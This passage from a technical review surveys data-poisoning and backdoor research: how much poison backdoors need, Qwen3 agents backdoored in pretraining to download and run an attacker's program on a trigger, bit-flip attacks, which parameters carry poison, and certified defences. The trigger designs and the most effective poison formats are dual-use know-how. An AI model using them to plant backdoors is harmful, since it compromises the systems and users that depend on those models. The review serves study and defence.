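Bowen and colleagues used the same 5,000 examples for every model, so a higher share of poison always meant more poisoned examples, and their results can't show whether the share or the number matters. In the main pretraining experiment of Souly and colleagues, larger models always had more clean data. Souly and colleagues propose that larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples while the additional clean data weakens it slightly, so the two effects could cancel.

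Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed is proportional to Dᵇ/Nᵃ, where D is the amount of clean data and N is the number of parameters. If only the poisoned share of the data mattered, b would be 1 and a would be 0. When D grows in proportion to N, the number needed grows as N to the power b − a. The number needed changed by a factor of at most 2.5 while N grew by a factor of almost 22, so b − a must lie between about −0.3 and 0.3. The effects of data and model size could both be close to zero, or both could be substantial and nearly cancel.

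Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of training text without changing model size, by training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount. The results changed little, but a fourfold range only limits b to less than about 0.66. The fine-tuning experiment covers a hundredfold range and is better evidence that b is small, at least for fine-tuning. An experiment could separate a from b by training several model sizes on several amounts of clean data, with enough different numbers of poisoned documents to find the minimum for each combination.

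The two studies also measure success differently. A rise in perplexity far above the threshold shows that an attack worked, but is a poor way to tell which of two models learned faster. Bowen and colleagues' graded scores are more sensitive to partial learning. Two of their three kinds of poison have no trigger, so they may not follow the same rule as a backdoor.

### A backdoor that survives later training

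A pretraining backdoor is much less useful to an attacker if later training removes it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The 250 documents that are enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining may therefore not be enough to compromise a finished product.

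In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process, from poisoned pretraining to a trained agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared in its input.

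One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything further. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Example conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger usually worked less well.

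Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. These are the results after all the clean training, with 0.1% poison of the more effective type.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

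Counting any success in 32 attempts gives high scores. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, an agent that obeyed the trigger in only 8% of attempts would score about 93%. The measure still makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success and can wait for many opportunities. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tasks were close to those of clean models. Testing the agent on ordinary tasks would therefore be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

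Clean post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low right after pretraining, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss the backdoor. This was probably because the model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations.

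The difference from Souly and colleagues' result may come from the poison's design, the behaviour it targets or the amount used. A rate of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried much lower rates too, and the largest model still sometimes obeyed the trigger at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the amount in the 250 documents, but the low-rate results come from single training runs.

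Like Bowen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues used the same dataset for every model size, so their results support an effect of model size but don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. The smallest model also saw about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, so part of the difference between them could come from how long each trained relative to its size. A stronger test would increase the clean data with model size, keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and measure the attack's success after post-training.

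## Which parameters carry a poisoned behaviour

Poisoned data change a model's behaviour by changing its parameters, but not every changed parameter contributes to the poisoned behaviour. Three properties of a parameter are easy to confuse. A parameter is fragile if changing it directly breaks the model. It is sensitive to poisoning if it changes a lot when an attacker alters the training data. It causes the poisoned behaviour if restoring its clean value removes that behaviour.

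In a spam filter, the weight that causes the poisoned behaviour, a fragile weight and the weight that differs most between a clean and a poisoned filter can be three different weights. Suppose an attacker adds spam emails that contain the word "xylophone" and are labelled "legitimate". Training gives "xylophone" a large negative weight, which causes the poisoned behaviour by letting other spam with that word through. The weight for "prize" is fragile because reversing its sign would make the filter misclassify a lot of ordinary mail, but the poison may barely change it. The weight that differs most may be the one for "aardvark", a listed word that appears in no training email. Without regularisation, training never changes that weight, so it keeps its random starting value, which might be −4 in one filter and 5 in the other.

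Researchers find fragile parameters by changing parameters in a trained model and measuring the damage. They find the ones that poisoning changes by comparing models trained on clean and poisoned data. To find which parameters cause the poisoned behaviour, they replace or retrain parts of the poisoned model and check whether the behaviour remains.

### Breaking a model by flipping bits

Computers store each parameter as a string of bits. An attacker can flip some of these bits on real hardware by accessing parts of the memory so often that neighbouring cells change, a technique called row hammer.

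The damage depends on which bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) studied networks whose weights are 8-bit integers. The first bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so the weight 3 is 00000011. Flipping the last bit gives 2, but flipping the first gives −125, close to the minimum of −128. Floating-point weights are even easier to corrupt, because flipping the highest exponent bit of a single random weight makes it enormous, which can ruin the network.

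Their attack, progressive bit search, repeats three steps.

1. In each layer, it uses the gradient to pick the bit whose flip should raise the loss most.
2. It flips each of these bits in turn, measures the actual loss on a small sample of images and restores the bit.
3. It permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most.

Flipping 13 bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. The network has 93 million bits, or about 11.6 million 8-bit parameters. Raghapur and Stamp incorrectly give the figure as 93 million parameters, eight times the actual number.

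Deeper networks were not much safer. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips needed to push accuracy below 11% was 10 for a 20-layer ResNet and 18 for a 56-layer one.

Raghapur and Stamp ran similar searches on classifiers for Android malware. Their dataset has 215 yes-or-no features for each of 15,036 apps, such as whether the app requests permission to read text messages. A linear support vector machine started at about 98.7% accuracy. Successive flips reduced this to 94.2%, 79.5%, 61.8%, 57.6% and 57.4%.

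They describe the result as close to random, but benign apps make up 57.36% of the dataset, so after five flips the classifier was probably labelling every app benign. The accuracies also seem to come from the 2,406 validation apps used to choose the flips, since some accuracies don't match any whole number of the 3,008 test apps. Using the same apps to choose the flips and measure their effect probably matters little with only five flips.

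The multilayer perceptron seemed more robust. Its accuracy fell gradually from about 94.6% when the search covered all layers, but dropped to near-random levels within 13 flips when the search covered only the output layer. Raghapur and Stamp conclude that the hidden layers spread importance over many weights, while the output layer is extremely fragile.

The two results are hard to reconcile, because a search over all layers can also choose bits in the output layer. The most damaging 13 flips in the whole network must therefore do at least as much harm as the most damaging 13 in that layer, so the gradual decline suggests that the wider search missed the most damaging flips. For the support vector machine, Raghapur and Stamp measured the effect of candidate flips across the whole model. For the perceptron, they tried flips only in the weights with the largest gradients, but a flip in a weight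 with a small gradient can still do great damage if it changes the weight by half its range.

Their broader conclusion that classical models are more brittle than neural ones is also doubtful. A hidden Markov model, which judges an app by how probable its sequence of features is, took about 24 bit flips to fall from 91% to 57% accuracy. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel stayed close to its original accuracy through many flips, although the search excluded sign bits for that model. ResNet-18, which has far more parameters than any of these models, broke after 13 flips.

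The location of fragile bits varies between networks. *DeepHammer* (2020) found most of them in the early layers of VGG and AlexNet, two older convolutional designs, but at both ends of ResNets. Limiting the size of the weights doesn't remove fragile bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) tested a ResNet-18 with binary weights, where a flip can only reverse a weight's sign, and reported accuracy reductions of 12.9% after two flips, 60.7% after three and 90.4% after five.

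### Comparing clean and poisoned weights

In linear regression, a comparison of clean and poisoned weights gives a clear answer. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, treats a backdoor trigger as one extra input feature and calculates its weight as

b = xᵀe / xᵀMx.

Here x records which training images contain the trigger, e is the remaining error of a model trained on the poisoned labels without the trigger feature, and M removes the part of x that the other pixels explain. If the trigger is unrelated to the other pixels, b is the average remaining error on the images that contain it. A second formula adjusts the old weights.

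Granziol tested this on MNIST with a small square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%. The predicted weights almost exactly matched those of a retrained model, and the change in the weights aligned with the trigger.

Deep networks are harder to compare, because even two runs on the same clean data end with different parameters if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. Some of these differences have no effect on the network's outputs. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs. Starting both runs from the same parameters helps, but a small early difference can still grow during training.

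Researchers need several clean runs to tell the effect of the poison from chance. If a layer differs by 10 between a clean and a poisoned run, and by 9 between two clean runs, the poison may explain very little of the difference.

The same poisoned behaviour can also appear in networks with very different parameters. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* used 50 networks with different random starts and data orders to prepare the label-only backdoor FLIP. The results suggest that FLIP does not rely on matching any particular training run.

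Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues compared weights in language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned the models to classify text and planted triggers such as "James Bond", each in 150 mislabelled examples. Several triggers worked in the same model, with success rates within about two percentage points of those for single triggers.

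They then measured the distance between the clean and poisoned versions of each weight matrix in Llama 3.2-3B, taking the square root of the summed squared differences. The embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, had the largest distance, at 1.56. The 14 matrices with the next-largest distances, from 1.09 to 1.14, all belonged to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately. The attention blocks, which move information between tokens, changed less.

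These distances depend on the size of each matrix. Attention matrices are about a quarter the size of MLP matrices on average, so the same change per parameter would give them half the distance. The embedding table holds 12.26% of the model's parameters, almost 16 times as many as a single MLP matrix. After correcting for size, its average parameter moved only about a third as far as the average parameter in the most-changed MLP matrix. The embeddings of a few tokens, such as those in the triggers, could still have changed a lot.

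Sivapiromrat and colleagues also conclude that poisoning changed the length of the weight vectors more than their direction, because the cosine similarities were close to 1. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, but all the listed values do, including 1.158 for the embedding table. Rounding errors might explain this, but the values are still poor evidence about direction. The researchers report no comparison between two clean runs, so we don't know how much of the distances is due to chance.

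### Poisoned and ordinary fine-tuning can look alike

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained one copy of GPT-2 to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users' false statements, and had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a better-behaved copy on these lists and a control copy on lists from the original GPT-2. After 250 of the sycophantic model's lists, the copy fine-tuned on them gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time.

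The weights changed in nearly the same pattern across the network in the poisoned and control models. In both, the embeddings and other shared parameters changed most. The size of the embedding table may partly explain this, because GPT-2's is more than five times as large as any one of its 12 layers. Harmless fine-tuning also produced large changes in the control model, so a large change in some part of the network is not a sign of poisoning.

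Vir and Bhatnagar go further and write that the two models moved in very similar directions. Each ended about 40 to 45 units from the starting point, and the two were about 35 units apart, so their directions differed by roughly 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the runs shared part of their movement. But the deviation was not small, because the gap between the models was about four fifths of the distance either had travelled.

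Vir and Bhatnagar also reduced the weights to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the weights vary most. The poisoned and control models moved in opposite directions along the second component, and they suggest that this component captures sycophancy. However, almost any two runs with these distances would show the same pattern. If two models start at the same point and end 50 degrees apart, the first component follows their shared movement and the second follows the difference between them. Comparing two control runs with different random seeds would show whether this difference has anything to do with sycophancy.

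### Resetting and retraining parts of a model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also tested which parts of their language models the backdoor needed. They reset some parts of a poisoned model to their pre-fine-tuning values, then retrained those parts for ten epochs on the same data without the poison. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over all triggers.

| Part reset and retrained | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen 2.5-3B | Gemma 2-2B |
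|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% | 90.3% | 98.5% |
| Embedding table | 86.6% | 88.9% | 95.1% |
| Later MLPs | 49.3% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| Earlier MLPs | 34.5% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| All MLPs | 26.8% | 23.8% | 26.8% |
| Embedding table and all MLPs | 23.0% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Whole model | 22.6% | 20.6% | 23.8% |

The models made the same error about 20% of the time when the text contained a harmless phrase instead of a trigger, so that is the lowest possible rate. Resetting the MLPs therefore removed most of the backdoor. Resetting the embedding table hardly affected the backdoor, even though that table was furthest from the clean model.

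The result for the embedding table is more conclusive, and *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) explains why. The paper studied networks that had memorised wrong labels. It first reset single layers to their starting values and found that the layers needed for mislabelled examples were also needed for correctly labelled ones. Resetting a layer can therefore destroy a memorised label simply by breaking the network.

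To avoid this problem, the paper retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples only. If the network still gives the mislabelled examples their wrong labels, the layer's old values were not needed to retain those labels. If it no longer does, the result is ambiguous, because retraining may have found one of many possible solutions, and another might have kept the wrong labels.

By this reasoning, the backdoor did not need the poisoned values in the embedding table. The MLP result is less certain because the MLPs hold 66% of Llama's parameters, so resetting them might remove almost anything the model learned in fine-tuning. Resetting an equal number of randomly chosen parameters would help show whether the effect is specific to MLPs. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also report no test that reset only the attention blocks. If a backdoor depends on several parts in sequence, resetting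 any one of them could stop it.

The comparison between earlier and later MLPs is fairer because both groups contain the same number of parameters. In Llama, however, the early group covers layers 0 to 20 and the late group layers 7 to 27, so they share 14 of their 21 layers. The difference in success rates suggests that the first seven layers matter more to the backdoor than the last seven, but it is little help in judging the 14 layers in between. All three models show the same ordering, which partly makes up for the lack of reported repeat runs.

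A complementary test would copy the poisoned MLPs into a clean model. If the backdoor appeared there, those MLPs would be enough to produce it. Researchers can also intervene on a network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. In activation patching, they copy some activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applies this to a backdoor. In the comparison run, neutral words replace the trigger so that the model still behaves coherently. Patching can show where information about the trigger passes through a network, but the parameters that process it may be in earlier layers.

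The location of a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 backdoor attacks and found that they created a few prominent neurons closely linked to the backdoor. Defences that prune or fine-tune such neurons worked well, even against attacks with invisible triggers. The paper's own attack, Grond, spreads the backdoor across the network by repeatedly pruning suspicious neurons while training the poisoned model. Grond requires control of the training process, so an attacker who can only flip labels could not use it.

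### How regularisation and model size affect poisoning

Regularisation can weaken a poisoned behaviour even when nobody knows which parameters carry it, because it limits how far all the parameters can move. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that dropout and weight decay, which penalises large weights, were ineffective against mislabelled data, but other studies find that regularisation helps a great deal. Much of this disagreement may come from differences in how strong the regularisation is and how the developer chooses that strength.

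Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained classifiers to minimise

L(clean) + βL(poison) + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of regularisation and β increases from 0 to 1. The faster the loss on triggered test images falls as β rises, the more easily the model learns the backdoor. At β = 0, this rate is a sum of the influence functions that estimate how training examples affect test examples.

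Strongly regularised classifiers generally learned the backdoor slowly. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images and a low attack success rate. For support vector machines with an RBF kernel, the best compromise combined strong regularisation with a smooth boundary. Fewer settings achieved both high accuracy and a low attack success rate when the trigger was larger or more visible. A linear model can learn a stronger trigger with a smaller weight, which incurs a smaller regularisation penalty.

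Cinà and colleagues also tracked the weights, which grew in linear classifiers as the model learned the backdoor. An RBF support vector machine with a highly flexible boundary could learn the backdoor without such growth. They did not apply these measures to deep networks, because a weight's effect there depends on its layer, and they call the problem unsolved.

For deep networks, they instead varied size and training time. They fine-tuned two pre-trained ResNets on ten ImageNet classes and obtained these attack success rates.

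| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every row, especially at the lower poisoning rate. It was also more accurate on clean images, so it may just have been better at learning. Longer training also made the attack more successful, but much less so at a poisoning rate of 15%. The slope measure hardly distinguished these networks. For the smallest step in β, it was above 0.995 on a scale from −1 to 1 in all eight cases, although the attack's success rate ranged from 42% to 95%.

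In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) studied indiscriminate attacks. They argued that earlier work underestimated regularisation by keeping its strength fixed. They instead chose the strength by measuring the loss on a small trusted dataset, and designed an attacker who accounts for this choice.

Under attack, logistic regression lost a lot of accuracy when it had no regularisation or a regularisation strength chosen before the attack. A very high fixed strength limited the damage but raised the error on clean data. When the strength was chosen using the trusted data, the model did well without an attack, and its error rose only moderately with up to 35% poison. The chosen strength increased with the amount of poison, then levelled off.

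The benefit was larger in neural networks with two hidden layers, probably because an attacker can change their decision boundaries in more ways. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave each layer its own regularisation strength. As they added poison, the strength chosen for the second and output layers rose faster than that for the first. They infer that indiscriminate poisoning affects later layers more, although the effect appeared more even across the layers under heavy poisoning.

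This evidence is indirect, because a layer's regularisation strength doesn't measure how much its weights changed or how much harm those changes caused. The layers also differ greatly in size, with the first layer of the MNIST network containing about 99% of its parameters. Using separate strengths gave nearly the same test error as using one strength for the whole network, so the finding is of little practical help in deciding which layer to protect. It also doesn't contradict the importance of early MLPs in the language-model experiment, which involved a backdoor and much larger networks.

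Granziol instead penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the image, such as a trigger. In a linear model, the penalty is equivalent to a stronger ordinary penalty on the weights. In a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it lowered the attack success rate but always reduced clean accuracy. Adding data augmentation greatly improved this trade-off, although augmentation was not effective on its own. Training for longer raised training accuracy but also made the backdoor more effective.

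### Fragility and poisoning in the same model

A simple calculation suggests that poisoning changes fragile parameters less than others. Suppose the loss has curvature h along one parameter. Changing that parameter directly by a small amount δ raises the loss by ½hδ². Poison that adds a gradient g moves the parameter by about g/h, which raises the clean loss by g²/(2h). High curvature therefore makes a parameter fragile but also hard to move with poisoned data, so a developer may not be able to use bit flips to find where a model is most vulnerable to poisoning.

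For example, suppose two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1. Changing each directly by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 for the first and 0.005 for the second. Poison with a gradient of 1 for each parameter reverses this order, because it moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 1, raising the loss by 0.005 and 0.5.

The calculation assumes small changes and an equal push on both parameters. Bit flips can be large, and poisoned examples may push harder on some parameters than on others. The calculation also describes fragility in a clean model, but poisoning can create new fragile parameters.

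*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) compares three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and two with different backdoors. An optimiser changed each neuron's weights, up to a set relative limit, to raise the loss on clean images. At every limit tested, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and they put most of the misclassified images in the attacker's target class.

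A plausible explanation is that the backdoored networks contain neurons that push strongly towards the target class but normally stay inactive without the trigger. Changing their parameters can activate them on clean images. In these networks, the neurons most sensitive to parameter changes therefore seem to be the ones that cause the poisoned behaviour, and the paper's defence is based on pruning them.

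An attacker who influences training can also make a network fragile on purpose. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) shows that the attacker can find parameters during training that leave the network highly vulnerable to later bit flips, and then needs only one or a few flips once the model is in use.

No published study appears to measure bit-flip fragility and label flipping on the same models. For a direct test, researchers could train one architecture from perhaps ten random starting points. From each start, they would train one model on clean labels, one with randomly selected labels flipped and one with chosen labels flipped, keeping the examples in the same order. They would also train a second model on clean labels from each start, with the examples in a different order, to measure how much the parameters vary by chance.

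They would then run the same bit search on every model, with the same number of candidate bits in each layer. For each layer, they would divide the average squared change under poisoning by the average squared difference between the two clean runs. They would also reset one layer at a time in the poisoned model, retrain it on clean labels and measure how many of the errors caused by the flips remain. Doing the same with random groups of parameters, each the same size as the layer, would show how much of any improvement comes just from retraining that many parameters.

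If the layers ranked similarly in all three tests and for most starting points, a bit search could help a defender decide where to look for poison. If poisoning changed the most fragile layers least, a model's resistance to bit flips would be weak evidence of its resistance to flipped labels.

The linear support vector machine for Android malware would be an easy model to start with. It has only 215 feature weights, and Raghapur and Stamp have already found that a few of them, mostly for features related to inter-process communication, are fragile. With standard regularisation, its training also has a single best solution, so differences between random seeds would hardly affect the comparison.

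## Proven limits on what flipped labels can do

A failed attack does little to prove that a prediction is safe, because no attack can try every set of flips and an untried set might succeed. DivideMix, for example, performed well against random flips but no better than standard training against BadLabel. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also notes that stronger attacks may be developed.

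A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. It covers every set of flips up to that size, including those nobody has tried. If an attack changes a prediction with 40 flips and a certificate covers 15, the smallest number that works is between 16 and 40. An exact certificate gives that smallest number. A low certificate may result from a crude method of proof, so it is not evidence that a model is weak.

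### The fewest flips that allow a chosen prediction

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who knows the victim will train a linear classifier, but not with which loss function or training procedure. For a two-class training set and one target input, they look for r, the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the label the attacker wants.

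Equivalently, r is the fewest mistakes a linear classifier can make on the original labels while giving the target the wanted label. The attacker would pick that classifier and flip only the labels of the training examples it misclassifies. In one example, the target is a handwritten 0 and the training set has 1,404 images of 0s and 4s. Relabelling two of the 0s as 4s is enough for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and classify the target as a 4.

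Gupta and colleagues also suggest a way for people to contest a model's decisions about them. Someone refused a loan, for example, could look for the few training labels that would reverse the decision if flipped, and challenge any that are wrong.

Deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The same is true of choosing preference flips. The proof translates vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a poisoning problem. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, have a road between each pair, and every road needs a guard in at least one of the two towns it connects. Covering all three roads takes guards in at least two towns, and any two will do. The proof gives each town its own input feature and adds one feature that all the roads share.

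| Example | Features equal to 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | A | Negative |
| Road from A to B | A, B and shared | Positive |
| Target | Shared | Attacker wants negative |

The target is negative only if the shared feature has a negative weight. A road can then be positive only if at least one of its towns has a positive weight, so the attacker must flip that town's label. Flipping the road's label instead never reduces the total number of flips. The fewest flips therefore correspond to the fewest guards.

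This argument works only for classifiers without a constant term, although Gupta and colleagues allow one. If every weight is 0.9 and the constant is −1, each town and the target score −0.1 and each road scores 1.7, so the attacker needs no flips. The theorem still holds if we add many copies of an all-zero example labelled positive, which stop the constant from being negative and make the original argument work.

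### Bounds from above and below

An exact search takes too long on large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound on r. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts and find the fewest mistakes that any linear classifier can make on each part while giving the target the wanted label. If the minimums for two parts are 3 and 5, r is at least 8, because any linear classifier that gives the target that label makes at least 3 mistakes on the first part and 5 on the second.

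For the upper bound, they add copies of the target with the wanted label to the training set, one more copy than there are training examples. They train a classifier on the enlarged set and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong. This count is a valid upper bound for any classifier that gives the target the wanted label, so they train ten and keep the lowest count.

They tested the method on 15 datasets. The table shows averages over the test inputs for six of them. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the wanted prediction after retraining on the flipped labels.

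| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as a share | Wanted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letter D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
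| Loans | 11,200 | 111.2 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The average upper bound ranged from about 1% to nearly 32% of the training labels. The average lower bound was less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, so the true number could be almost anywhere below the upper bound.

The lower bounds are often close to zero because small parts are easy to fit. A linear classifier can usually fit any labels if it has at least as many features as examples. A second version of the movie-review data has 768 features per review, produced by the language model BERT. Splitting its 6,920 reviews into 20 parts leaves 346 in each, so the minimum for each part is probably zero. The average lower bound for that version was 0.00. Larger parts would give better bounds but take much longer to solve.

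### Mistakes that need no attacker

By definition, r also counts mistakes that even the best linear classifier makes on clean data. If that classifier gets 1,500 training examples wrong, r is at least 1,500 for every target, even when the attacker wants the label that the target already receives.

These mistakes seem to make up most of the upper bound on some datasets. For the movie reviews in the table, the average was 1,758 flips with a standard deviation of only 24 across the 872 test reviews, so the count depended very little on the target. An older method based on influence functions, which uses access to the victim's model, needed an average of only 67 flips on the same data. Retraining then gave the wanted prediction 61% of the time.

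Ordinary training can change a prediction without fitting every label. The earlier calculation has ten identical examples with x = 1, nine positive and one negative. A classifier with a single weight and no constant gives them all the same class as a target with x = 2. The attacker has to flip all nine positive labels for such a classifier to fit every label and predict negative for the target, but logistic regression changes its prediction at the fifth flip.

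A better lower bound for a learner that only minimises its number of training mistakes is (r − e)/2 flips, where e is the fewest mistakes on clean data by a classifier that keeps the target's current prediction. The bound holds because each flip can narrow the difference between r and e by at most two. In the ten-example model it is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, the number of flips that produces a tie. Reporting e alongside r would show how much of r comes from the attack.

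The value of r can also be too low for a real attack, because r requires only that a suitable classifier exists. On the handwritten digits, retraining gave the wanted prediction only 17% of the time, probably because several classifiers fit the flipped labels about equally well and training usually found a different one. The bounds therefore describe what the training labels allow, but do not certify a particular trained model's prediction.

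Counting clean mistakes may also explain why label sanitisation lowered measured robustness on 13 of the 15 datasets. More consistent labels leave fewer mistakes to count, even if they make a real attack harder.

Gupta and colleagues name non-linear classifiers as the next step for their lower bound. Adding up the minimum for each part would still give a valid bound for any family of models, but that bound would be useless for large neural networks. These networks can fit almost any set of labels, so some network will fit all the clean labels and still give the target whatever label the attacker wants, which by this definition means the attacker needs no flips. A useful guarantee for deep networks must take the training procedure into account.

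### Voting over noisy copies of the labels

A developer can make a classifier provably resistant to label flips by adding random flips to the training data. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an imaginary vote among many classifiers, each trained on its own copy of the data with each label flipped with probability q. A few flips by an attacker only slightly change the mixture of noisy copies and cannot overturn a clear majority.

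With two classes, if the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the prediction is safe against any number of flips up to

ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

If q is 0.4 and p is 0.99, this gives 19.9, so the certificate covers 19 flips. If q is 0.1 and p is unchanged, it gives 0.9, which is too low to certify even one flip. More noise reduces the effect of each of the attacker's flips, but it also makes the vote closer.

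Running this vote directly would be impractical. Certifying 100 flips with q = 0.1 would require the losing class to get no more than about one vote in 10¹⁵³, which no sample of classifiers could confirm. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use linear classifiers with squared error, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a bound on the vote without training an ensemble, using about as much computation as ordinary classification. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same majority.

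The linear classifier can use features from a deep network, provided that network was trained without the attacker's labels. On CIFAR-10 with self-supervised features, the classifier labelled half of the test images correctly, with a guarantee that flipping up to 175 training labels (0.35%) would not change those predictions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared their smoothed classifier with an undefended one on 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. A simple attack could change more than 99% of the undefended classifier's predictions, using at most 23 flips for each. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test photographs. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so developers have to replace their existing model to get it.

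### Voting among separately trained models

Another approach, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A flipped label changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models classify a photograph, with 700 votes for "ship", 180 for "plane" and 120 for other classes. In the worst case, each flip moves one vote from "ship" to "plane" and narrows the gap by two. After 259 flips, "ship" still leads by 441 to 439. The next flip ties them at 440, and "plane" wins if ties go to the class listed first. The certificate covers 259 flips. In general, the number of flips covered is the gap between the top two classes, minus one if the runner-up would win a tie, then divided by two and rounded down.

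The certificate can never exceed k/2, so a stronger guarantee requires more models, each with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who can only flip labels and for one who can add or remove any examples. The certified number in the table is the largest attack size at which at least half of all test images are proven to still be classified correctly.

| Models | Label flips certified | Clean accuracy | Added or removed examples certified | Clean accuracy |
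|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 9 | 70.2% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 5 | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | none | 44.5% |

The difference is large because the images can still be trusted if the attacker can change only labels. All 1,000 models can then share features that a network learned from the full set of images without labels, and each model only has to train a linear classifier on 50 labelled examples. Against arbitrary poison, each model has to learn everything from its own 50 or so images, and the models' average accuracy falls to 23%.

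Training the 1,000 linear classifiers took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting time spent on the shared features, but the work can run in parallel. The method can also use complete deep networks, though the results for arbitrary poison show how much accuracy they lose when each is trained on little data.

Easier tasks allow much stronger guarantees. A specialised version was 95.5% accurate at telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, and all its correct predictions were guaranteed to stay the same even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (46%) were flipped. The two digits look so different that a network can probably separate them without labels, so the labels only need to show which group is which.

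According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers images with a backdoor trigger, as long as the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

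### Bounding all the parameters that training could reach

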